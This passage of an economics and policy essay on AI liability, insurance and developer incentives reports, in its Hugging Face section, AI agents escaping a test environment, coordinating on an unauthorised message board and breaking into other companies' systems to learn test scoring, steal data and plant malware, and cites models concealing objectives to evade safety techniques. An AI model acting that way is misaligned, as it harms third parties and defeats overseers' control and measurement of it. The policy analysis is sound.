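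In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that the two effects cancel for a company with no competitors when the harm it doesn't pay for, divided by the harm it does pay for, equals its customers' gains divided by its profit. The company then releases a model at the right time. In Baker's example, the company pays for $400 billion of harm and leaves 11.5 times as much, $4.6 trillion, unpaid, so customers would have to gain $11.50 for every dollar of profit. The company is too cautious about releasing the model if they gain more than that, and releases it too soon if they gain less.

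Choi and colleagues show that this balance can break down when a second company enters the market. Each may release too early to get ahead, or wait too long, hoping the other will discover the dangers first. They assume that a company can withdraw a model that turns out to be unsafe, but a company can't withdraw an open-weight model.

Benefits that a company isn't paid for can justify releasing a useful model without justifying weak precautions. On Baker's figures, the company's precautions and the remaining harm cost society $122 million in total, so a model that brings its users $1 billion in benefits is well worth releasing. But spending another $22 million on prevention would avert $100 million of expected harm without reducing those benefits.

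That separation fails when the precaution is to delay a model's release, because users then go without the model for months. Someone who expects great benefits from AI can therefore support audits and better safeguards while opposing a general slowdown, which is roughly Ball's position.

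## What companies, investors and other industries show about incentives

Baker's company is imaginary, and no AI company has yet caused a disaster on the scale he assumes. But factory owners and oil drillers have often left behind damage they couldn't pay for, and economists have measured how such companies' behavior changes when the law makes them pay for more or less of it. The conduct of AI companies is harder to interpret, because a cautious decision can come from conscience, commercial interest or fear of regulation.

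### Factories and oil wells

Under the US Superfund law, companies must pay to clean up land they have polluted. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) mentions three companies that faced claims of $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of the money.

Many polluting plants belong to subsidiaries, so it matters whether the parent company must pay when the subsidiary can't. Some federal courts used to hold a parent liable just for being able to control the subsidiary. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected that test and ruled that parents are liable as operators only if they ran the polluting plant themselves.

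The ruling created a natural experiment because it gave parent companies new protection in some parts of the country, while courts elsewhere had already applied a narrow rule. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two areas, using data on 6,953 parent companies. Over the next five years, the newly protected plants' toxic ground pollution rose by 5 to 9 per cent relative to the others. Their output didn't rise, but they cut back by 15 to 17 per cent on changes to equipment and production methods that would have reduced pollution. The effect was strongest in the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's model predicts. Investors seem to have welcomed the lower liability, since shares in the most exposed parent companies gained about 1 per cent around the time of the oral arguments.

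Texas made the opposite change with a 2001 law that required oil and gas producers to buy insurance against damage that exceeded their own assets. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based the premiums on a driller's safety record and ability to pay. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small producers then did much less environmental harm and also produced less. Larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production. Some high-cost drilling stopped, and its harm may have outweighed its benefits. Such a rule can also drive out producers worth keeping, because paperwork and underwriting can raise the price of cover above the expected damage.

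Companies can also pass a liability to someone less able to pay. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found that oil and gas companies often sell low-revenue wells, which are especially likely to go to companies with lower revenue. The wells produce about as much as before, but the new owners are less likely to plug them when they run dry. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. An AI developer could similarly leave its riskiest products to a small, thinly funded company.

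In these industries, companies took less care when they had less to lose. An AI developer worth more than a trillion dollars can pay for ordinary accidents, as a large oil company can pay to plug its wells. But a $5 trillion cyberattack could cost more than the developer is worth, which would make it more like the small Texan drillers.

The studies are a poor guide to how far AI companies underspend on safety. Factory pollution is familiar and fairly easy to measure, but no developer knows the odds of a catastrophe. *Bestfoods* also left other pollution rules in force, and without them emissions might have risen by more than the 5 to 9 per cent observed.

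### The restricted release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company decided not to offer it to the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access so they could look for flaws in their own products before attackers had comparable tools. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among them. By early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

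In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), the independent software developer Simon Willison judged the restriction justified. Anthropic gave up about two months of public sales. According to the unofficial site mythos.one, it released Fable 5, which passes risky requests to a weaker model, on 9 June and offered its partners $100 million in free usage.

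Holding Mythos back may have cost Anthropic less than these figures suggest. Some of the partners are large technology companies that Anthropic would want as customers anyway, and the announcement was excellent publicity for the model. Anthropic was probably also short of computing power, since it has admitted underestimating how much it would need. If criminals had used Mythos to shut down hospitals in its first week on sale, the damage to the company would have been severe. A developer that cared only about profit could therefore have made the same decision.

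The episode shows that a leading company will sometimes delay a release when no law requires it, though the company might have acted differently if a rival had already been selling an equally capable model.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic had once promised to pause training, not just delay a release, if its safeguards weren't ready. The promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which is a safety framework of the kind that California now requires. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the older versions defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

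*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical blog post, points to a clause that from the beginning let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. In October 2024 the company replaced some numerical thresholds with looser descriptions. Within a week SaferAI, which grades AI developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. Such a grade can show that a policy has become weaker on paper, but a company may still ignore a well-written policy.

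Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from version 3.0 of its safety policy, published on 24 February 2026. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

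Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as an improvement that would make its decisions more transparent and the company more accountable. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It provides for published risk reports and outside reviews of them, and has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors". The company has largely replaced its promise to stop with promises to explain its decisions. Outsiders can more easily criticise a dangerous decision, but the company can still go ahead with it.

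Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its word. He adds that some now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless, and that other companies have little reason to promise what Anthropic would not.

Anthropic's explanation is close to what Gan's model of the race predicts. A company that pauses alone bears all the losses from the delay, while the danger from its rivals remains. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down on its own without help from regulators. They could be sincere and also find this position convenient, but whether or not they are sincere, the public can't rely on a voluntary promise to stop.

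### Conscience, profit and fear of regulation

A company's motives for restraint matter because they determine when the restraint will end. A company that holds back to please customers will stop holding back once they prefer a more capable product, and one that fears regulation will relax when the government loses interest. A company with moral objections should keep holding back even when this loses money, at least if it thinks its restraint does some good.

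In February 2026, the same month that Anthropic dropped the pause, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models because the company had refused to let the military use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic objected to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated the company a supply chain risk. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The company has asked the full court to rehear the case.

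Anthropic would have given in if it had mainly feared the government. Profit could explain its refusal only if the company expected customers and employees to admire the decision enough to make up for the lost business. Conscience therefore probably played a part, although Anthropic had just given up its best-known safety promise.

The two decisions are consistent if Anthropic makes sacrifices only when it expects them to work. It could limit how its own models were used by refusing the military's terms, whatever its rivals did, but pausing alone might only have let less careful companies overtake it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds the same pattern in the company's later plans, which are to accept outside evaluators on its own but slow down only if the whole industry does.

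If this reading is right, better motives won't end the race, because even a conscientious company will wait for a rule that binds its competitors. Fear of regulation also fits the timing. Anthropic dropped the pause while the administration was dismissing such worries, and the six companies in the White House accord signed it after the administration had changed its position. One company's decisions over a few months can't show which motive was stronger or what its rivals would do.

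### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tests a different part of the theory. The damage was small enough that OpenAI could easily have paid for all of it. According to Shavell, a company has good reason to be careful if it can pay for the harm and expects to have to.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, report that one of the models that escaped from OpenAI's test was already public and another was not yet released. The models got out through an unknown software flaw. Hugging Face's security staff noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI says it did too.

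Freedman and Hadfield write that the models were trying to get the answers to their test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026), the independent evaluator METR reached a slightly different conclusion, that the agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

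Anthropic then searched its records. According to Freedman and Hadfield, it found that a contractor's mistake had left one of its test systems online months earlier, and that its models had used the connection to get into three other companies' systems. They took data from one company and left malicious software at another. Nobody noticed at the time. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, adds that one model used a password it had found to get administrator access, then changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

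Both companies could easily have paid damages, so the judgment-proof problem doesn't explain these failures. They may have been in a hurry, underestimated what their agents could do, or thought that nobody was likely to trace an accident to them. Anthropic's victims might indeed never have learned who was responsible. Having more money to lose wouldn't fix any of these problems, but an inspector who checked whether test systems were really isolated could help with all of them.

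Bad luck might explain one accident, but it is a less convincing explanation for similar failures at two leading developers and a more recent one at Meta, which Freedman and Hadfield also mention.

The disclosures count in the companies' favour. OpenAI could not easily have stayed silent, because its victim had already noticed the attack, but Anthropic reported break-ins that nobody outside the company knew about. Freedman and Hadfield reply that the public still depends on each company's willingness to disclose the next incident. Freedman has a stake in the argument because he runs Fathom, which promotes private auditors as the remedy, but he is right that outsiders cannot easily check whether a company keeps a promise to disclose.

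### What the break-in has cost

Customers don't seem to have punished OpenAI much. Two months after the attack, the company reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026, when the public learned of the break-ins, and that the reason was how well the models worked. Customers apparently chose the more useful product, and they may also have seen no safer company to move to, because Anthropic had just admitted to similar accidents.

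Legal consequences came more slowly. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI*. If the state wins, developers will have to assume that courts may hold them responsible for what their agents do during tests. That would raise q in the earlier formula, and so increase the amount worth spending on prevention.

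The Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) describes an inquiry into possible violations of consumer protection law, which reportedly covers safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. That law deals with unfair and deceptive practices, so it is not well suited to deciding how securely a company should run an experiment.

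Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, according to Reuters. The Next Web (2026), in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, notes that some lawyers think a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the AI Act.

By early December, nearly five months after the attack, none of these proceedings had produced a penalty. That isn't surprising for a lawsuit less than three weeks old or an investigation that hadn't formally begun. But an executive deciding whether to delay a release for another month of testing knows the delay will have a commercial cost, while any legal penalty for releasing early is distant and uncertain.

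### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering on 26 October 2026. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, calculates that the section on risks takes up about 30 per cent of the document. Meta's equivalent section had 15,600 words, according to Mills. Among much else, Anthropic told investors that:

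- advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy;
- its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they are aligned may decline;
- capabilities may advance faster than the company can develop and test safeguards;
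- the harm from a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of the entire insurance industry;
- delaying, restricting or withholding a model for safety reasons could weaken its competitive position.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic told its future owners that caution might cost them money. That warning is the best evidence in the filing for the incentive argument.

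Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because investors find it harder to sue over a risk that was disclosed to them. The length of Anthropic's list therefore doesn't show how worried the company is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays the danger down, since it mentions extinction only briefly and mostly treats misaligned AI as an ordinary technical problem. But the prospectus does show that the company knew of these dangers, which could matter in court after an accident. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic even warns that others may use its public statements about AI risk against it in litigation.

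He mainly objects that Anthropic covers the financial risks of AI to its shareholders but not the harm its products could do to everyone else. He wants a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover that harm. The omission illustrates the externality well, though it isn't a sign of callousness, because a prospectus exists to inform investors about their own money.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a wider public purpose. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less for this reason. The share price rose 17 per cent on the first day of trading, which gave little sign of such a discount.

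That rise can't show whether investors take catastrophes seriously. Suppose they believed Baker's figure of 1 in 10,000 for a disaster that would wipe out a company worth $1.75 trillion. The expected loss would be $175 million, or 0.01 per cent of the company's value. The price moved 1,700 times as much in a day for other reasons. Even a shareholder who was very worried about the danger could do little, because the founders hold a special class of share that, in Mowshowitz's reading, lets them largely run the company indefinitely.

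Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that a serious accident with any developer's model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, and so hurt its own business (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). This risk gives AI companies a common interest in safety. Gordon Goldstein of the Council on Foreign Relations builds a proposal on that interest in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*. He expects Washington to stay deadlocked for years, so he calls on the leading companies to agree on common tests and reporting rules and to jointly fund an independent research centre.

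Goldstein himself calls this a long shot. A voluntary coalition could not penalise a member that cheated, and a member losing customers could leave for the same reason Anthropic gave for abandoning its pause.

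## Whether liability and insurance can close the gap

A company can't opt out of a court judgment as it can a voluntary agreement. If careless developers had to pay damages or higher insurance premiums, they would have a reason to take care without an official telling them how. This works only if victims can win in court and someone has the money to pay them.

### What a victim has to prove

Suppose a gang uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies. Her family could sue the developer for negligence. The rules vary between American states, but the family would generally have to prove all of the following:

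- The developer had a legal duty to take reasonable care to protect people like her. Courts are often unwilling to make one stranger protect another from criminals.
- The developer breached that duty, for example by leaving out a safeguard that a reasonable developer would have used.
- The breach caused the death, meaning that she would have lived if the developer had been careful. This is hard to prove if the gang could have used another company's model, or if nobody knows which model it used.
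- The death was closely enough connected to the breach for it to be fair to hold the developer responsible. A deliberate crime by somebody else often breaks this connection, and lawyers then call it a superseding cause. It doesn't break the connection if the crime was the very danger that made the developer's conduct careless.
- The harm is of a kind that the law compensates. Death and injury qualify, but a shop that lost a week's sales because its bank was offline usually can't recover a purely financial loss.

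Courts have reached different conclusions about whether a company can be liable for harm caused by someone else's crime. In 1998 a federal appeals court ruled against victims of the Oklahoma City bombing who had sued a manufacturer of ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser in the bomb, because the bombers' crime broke the causal link between the manufacturer's conduct and the victims' injuries. In 2003 a federal judge in New York let victims of the September 11 attacks go ahead with claims against airlines and airport security companies, whose checks existed to stop hijackers. An AI developer, like the fertiliser manufacturer, sells a product with countless innocent uses, but it also has safeguards comparable to airport security checks, since it tests for dangerous abilities and can watch how customers use the product. After publishing safety frameworks and warning investors about misuse, it could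 hardly argue that nobody had foreseen the crime.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks victims should not have to prove carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?* he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, for which the law already imposes strict liability. Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) describes the objections of another legal scholar, Kevin Frazier, who thinks it is too early to rely on existing tort law while AI norms are still forming and fears that differing state rules would hurt small developers. Even under strict liability, a victim's family would have to connect the death to the model, and a large enough disaster would still bankrupt the company.

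### Making a developer pay for more than it can lose

Several proposals try to deal with that last problem. They differ in who pays before a disaster and who pays after it.

| Proposal | Before a disaster | After a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for near misses | The developer pays after a smaller accident | The developer pays what it can |
| Shared residual liability | Nobody pays | The developer pays what it can, then its competitors pay |
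| Compulsory insurance | The developer pays a yearly premium | The insurer pays up to the policy limit, then the developer pays |
| Catastrophe bonds | The developer pays interest to investors | The investors lose the money they put in |
| Government indemnity | The developer pays a fee for each training run | The government pays |

Punitive damages are money that a court awards on top of compensation. Weil argued in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that current law limits them too tightly. He would use them to make a company pay for a catastrophe it nearly caused. In AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the host raised the problem that nobody can sue after the world has ended. Damages for a near miss avoid this problem because the company pays while it still has money and courts still exist.

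Baker's example shows how large the award would have to be. The company in it would leave $4.6 trillion of the damage unpaid. At odds of 1 in 10,000, that is $460 million of expected harm that the company ignores. Suppose the same careless practices have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a small accident. Punitive damages of $46 billion for that accident would add $460 million to the company's expected costs, which equals the harm it ignores. But if small accidents were ten times rarer, the award would have to be $460 billion, more than the $400 billion the company can lose.

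American courts would struggle to award such punitive damages. They usually reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that an award ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. In 2007 it also ruled that a jury may not punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case, a group that would include nearly everyone a catastrophe would hurt.

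The method also works only if someone notices the near miss. The break-in at Hugging Face is a nearly ideal case, because the victim knew about it and the developer admitted responsibility. A failed biological plot would probably stay secret, so the gap would remain widest for bioweapons, one of the two dangers Ball most wants the state to address.

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes making the other frontier companies pay whatever damages the responsible company can't. A formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and revenue would set each company's share. Friedman expects the companies to watch one another, agree on safety practices and share safety tools, because each might have to help pay for its rivals' mistakes. He would exempt these agreements from antitrust law, but Teachout fears that doing so would create a cartel.

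If four rivals could also pay $400 billion each, victims could collect up to $2 trillion, or 40 per cent of their losses. They would probably get less, because a catastrophe would lower the value of every AI company at once. The company that caused it would lose $400 billion with or without the scheme, so its incentive to be careful would improve only if its rivals could see what it was doing and had some way to stop it. The formula doesn't help much either, because computing power and revenue measure a company's size rather than how careful it is. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme would also achieve little if courts rarely found developers liable.

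### What insurers will and won't cover

Insurers are now trying to avoid AI losses. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude such losses from business policies. One insurer, W. R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a business could lose its cover because an opposing lawyer mentioned AI. Insurers don't always use the exclusions that regulators approve, and AIG says it has no current plans to apply its own.

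More than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from older policies that don't mention AI, Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Insurers collected no premium for that risk, and some will learn what they cover only when a court rules on it.

Some companies sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 and pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million of cover per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. Frontier developers need far more cover than this. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, which is less than 0.01% of the damage in Ball's imagined attack. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds.

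Insurers have two main reasons for caution. A flaw in a widely used model could cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day, whereas a fire insurer can pay for one burnt house with premiums from thousands that didn't burn. Insurers also can't easily see how a customer uses AI, so they can't tell a careful business from a careless one.

The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think these worries are exaggerated. They expect a market for AI cover to develop as one did for cyberattacks, although that took about 20 years. An industry report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI reaches a similarly hopeful conclusion. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* summarises its forecast that policies worth billions could exist by 2030 if the industry cooperates on data and standards. But the report says insurers will need special arrangements for catastrophes,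 possibly including government backstops.

### When compulsory insurance makes companies safer

In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes compulsory insurance as an alternative to Ball's auditors. Like Stout, he expects auditors to be lenient with the developers who pay them, whereas an insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay claims. He notes that fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894 to test electrical equipment, because they lost money when buildings burned. An AI policy would cover the whole developer for a year, and the insurer would reassess it after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of an open-weight model. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay.

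The law has to require developers to carry insurance, because a judgment-proof developer has little reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay. Insurance also depends on liability law, as Weil and Arnold (2025) told California's expert group, because developers don't need cover for lawsuits that can't succeed.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, since the insurer pays for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh moral hazard. An insurer can inspect the company, charge more for risky behaviour, refuse cover or pay for safety research. Trout finds the most room for improvement where other incentives to be careful are weak, as with catastrophes that hurt people who aren't customers.

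Trout therefore wants to require only a few major developers to carry insurance, and only for catastrophes, not routine losses. Ideally they would all belong to one specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Competing insurers might charge too little to win business, and a developer could shop around for a lenient one. A single insurer would also benefit from safety research that helps all its members. A post from the Institute for Law & AI compares this to a company that insures a whole neighbourhood and gains from each fire-resistant house. Trout would bar developers from meeting the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers, because only the developer's own money would back the policy. He works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but he says that it didn't fund the research.

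The effect of an insurance requirement depends on how large the policy is compared with the company's own assets. Texas's insurance rule made small oil drillers safer partly because they had little money. A $5 billion policy would do the same for a small AI developer. But a company that can lose $400 billion would have paid the first $5 billion of damages anyway, so the insurer would inspect the company without putting any more money at risk. To extend the company's liability, the cover would have to start where its own money runs out, and no insurer sells anything close to that.

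Weil accepts that private insurers can't cover the most extreme losses. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe is itself judgment-proof and has little more reason than a paid auditor to worry about that outcome. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and would keep these risks under public oversight. He also argues that precautions against ordinary claims, such as better containment and monitoring of agents, would prevent many catastrophes. That is plausible for accidents like the one at Hugging Face, but less so for biological misuse, because a safeguard against helping with a pathogen would prevent few ordinary claims.

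The history of cyber insurance is discouraging. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose study CSIS discusses, found that insurers focused more on competing on price and breadth of cover than on demanding good security. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped to finance the criminals. CSIS concludes that AI insurers need independent verifiers and shared data on incidents. Fathom, which promotes such verifiers, sponsored the CSIS project, but the history of cyber insurance independently supports the conclusion.

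### Bonds and a government fee

Catastrophe bonds would raise money from investors and not from insurers. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes how they would work:

1. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets.
2. The developer pays them interest each year. The rate depends partly on an independent safety index, so a safer developer pays less.
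3. If a defined catastrophe happens, the entity uses the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends.

The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year. They would want the developer to cover that loss and pay another four to six times that amount for taking an unfamiliar risk, making 10 to 14 per cent a year in total. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could together support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million. The proposal suggests the market might later grow to $3 billion to $5 billion.

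Even $5 billion is only a thousandth of the loss in Ball's example. Outsiders could still learn something useful about each developer from the index, but a company wouldn't delay a model that earns billions to get a discount on a $10 million bill. The bonds also need a clear rule for when investors pay. Payment could depend on a court's ruling, which would be accurate but slow, or on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to a set amount of resources, which would be faster but might not match the damage.

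Trout (2024) proposed that the government provide the insurance itself. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a certain size, and the government would promise to pay for a disaster. In principle this could close the whole incentive gap, because the company pays before a disaster could bankrupt it. On Baker's figures, the right fee for a company that took no precautions would be $500 million, the full expected harm. An official who thought the disaster ten times less likely would charge $50 million.

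The fee would also have to fall when a company took more care. Trout recommended basing it on effective compute, a measure of computing power that adjusts for improvements in algorithms. If the fee depended only on that, a developer could reduce it by training a smaller model but not by adding safeguards.

### Nuclear power and terrorism

The United States already has versions of these schemes. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each nuclear plant site must have $500 million of private insurance, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With the private insurance and a possible surcharge, the total is about $16.3 billion, and the industry's liability is capped there (Congressional Research Service,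 2025). Congress has promised only to consider whether victims need more. The act runs until the end of 2065.

Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. That was less than the $140 million they had available, so the accident didn't test whether other reactor owners would pay for a competitor's disaster.

The Price-Anderson Act, often cited as a model for AI, limited liability to encourage investment in nuclear power. A similar limit could make AI companies less careful. If Baker's company could lose no more than $16.3 billion, its expected loss from the attack would be only $1.6 million, and it would spend nothing on prevention. CSIS adds that there are few reactors, all at known sites and under one regulator, whereas thousands of businesses run the same AI models. It still prefers Price-Anderson's layered coverage to a pure government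 guarantee, because the industry would pay before taxpayers did. AIUC's industry report outlines an AI version with about $500 million of private insurance and a shared fund in the low tens of billions of dollars.

Before 2001, most commercial insurance policies covered terrorism without mentioning it, much as many policies now cover AI. After the September 11 attacks cost them about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, insurers began to exclude terrorism, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 required insurers to offer terrorism coverage again and had the government share the largest losses.

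The government pays only if an attack certified as terrorism causes more than $200 million of insured losses. Each insurer first covers its own losses up to 20 per cent of its relevant premiums from the previous year. The government pays 80 per cent of the rest, and the insurer pays 20 per cent. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $700 million of losses would therefore pay $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million. Combined payments by all insurers and the government cannot exceed $100 billion a year. The Treasury must recover some of its spending through surcharges on later premiums if the industry's losses are small enough.

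According to the Office of Senator Crapo's *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, when the act lapsed briefly in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had already prepared took effect immediately and terrorism cover became effectively unavailable. Crapo was arguing for an extension, and the lapse was too short for insurers to develop new products. Still, after 12 years of experience they weren't willing to carry the risk alone even for a few weeks. In December 2026 Congress passed an extension to 2034, which was awaiting the president's signature when Hemenway (2026) wrote *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*.

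This programme compensates victims but doesn't make developers more careful. The hospital buys the policy and the government helps pay the claim, while the company whose model the attackers used pays nothing into the scheme. Most cyberattacks also wouldn't qualify. FDD (2026), a national security think tank, told the Treasury that terrorism is probably a fraction of the cyber risk that companies want to insure, and asked for a separate federal programme.

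### Putting a price on a disaster that hasn't happened

Insurers usually set prices by looking at past losses, but there has been no AI catastrophe. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose borrowing a method from the terrorism programme. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires all but the smallest insurers to estimate their total losses and how much they and the government would each pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malicious software.

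In one earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion, well over twice the programme's yearly cap. Carpenter and colleagues want the government to run the same exercise for AI disasters. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, and they expect that writing the scenarios would itself suggest ways to prevent such disasters.

The exercise would estimate how much a disaster might cost but not how likely it is, and an insurer needs both to set a premium for Anthropic. Two insurers could agree that an attack would cost $240 billion and still quote premiums that differ by a factor of a hundred. The answers also cover only insured losses, so the estimated cost will fall as insurers exclude more AI risks. The proposal is still a sound and cheap way to decide which defences to pay for.

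### What the state still has to do

Nearly all these schemes depend on the state. Punitive damages on Weil's scale would require courts or legislatures to change the law. Shared liability would make companies pay for their competitors' disasters, which few would agree to without a statute. The state would have to impose compulsory insurance and training fees, and even the optimistic industry report expects that catastrophes may need a government backstop. Developers can buy ordinary insurance and issue bonds without new laws, but the amounts on offer are tiny compared with the losses a catastrophe could cause. Someone who opposes all special intervention in AI therefore can't simply point to insurance as the alternative.

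The form of intervention still matters, because under Weil's plan officials wouldn't have to decide which models are safe, and each company could look for the cheapest way to reduce its premium. That should appeal to Ball, who fears that officials will decide who may use the best models. But officials would have to choose how much insurance to require. Weil also leaves the most extreme risks to public oversight, and those are the risks for which Ball makes his exception.

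Developers could prove this conclusion wrong by buying tens of billions of dollars of insurance for harm to strangers, without a legal requirement or government guarantee. The policies would have to cover large cyberattacks and epidemics, and the premiums would have to change what developers do, for example by leading one to delay a release until its insurer was satisfied. Insurers would also have to keep selling the policies after their first very large loss, as they failed to do with terrorism insurance in 2001.

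If policies worth billions appear by 2030 but cover only faulty software and chatbot errors, Abraham and Sharkey will have been right about ordinary AI losses, but catastrophic losses will still be uninsured. Shavell's theory predicts that no company will choose to insure against damage greater than its own worth. If AI developers chose to buy such insurance, that would contradict the theory and weaken the economic argument for intervention.

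## How serious the risk of AI-enabled mass cyberattack is

NotPetya, the most expensive cyberattack on record, did about $10 billion of damage in 2017. Baker's imaginary company could lose $400 billion before going bankrupt, so it could have paid for that damage forty times over. A cyberattack will therefore make a large developer judgment-proof only if AI helps people do far more damage than any attacker has done so far. AI models have become much better at breaking into networks, and criminals and spies have begun to use them, but the evidence on how much harm this could cause is much weaker.

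### What models can do

The most detailed tests come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, that a model must attack from start to finish without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates the weakly defended network of a small company. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos also solved 73 per cent of a set of expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model could solve a year earlier.

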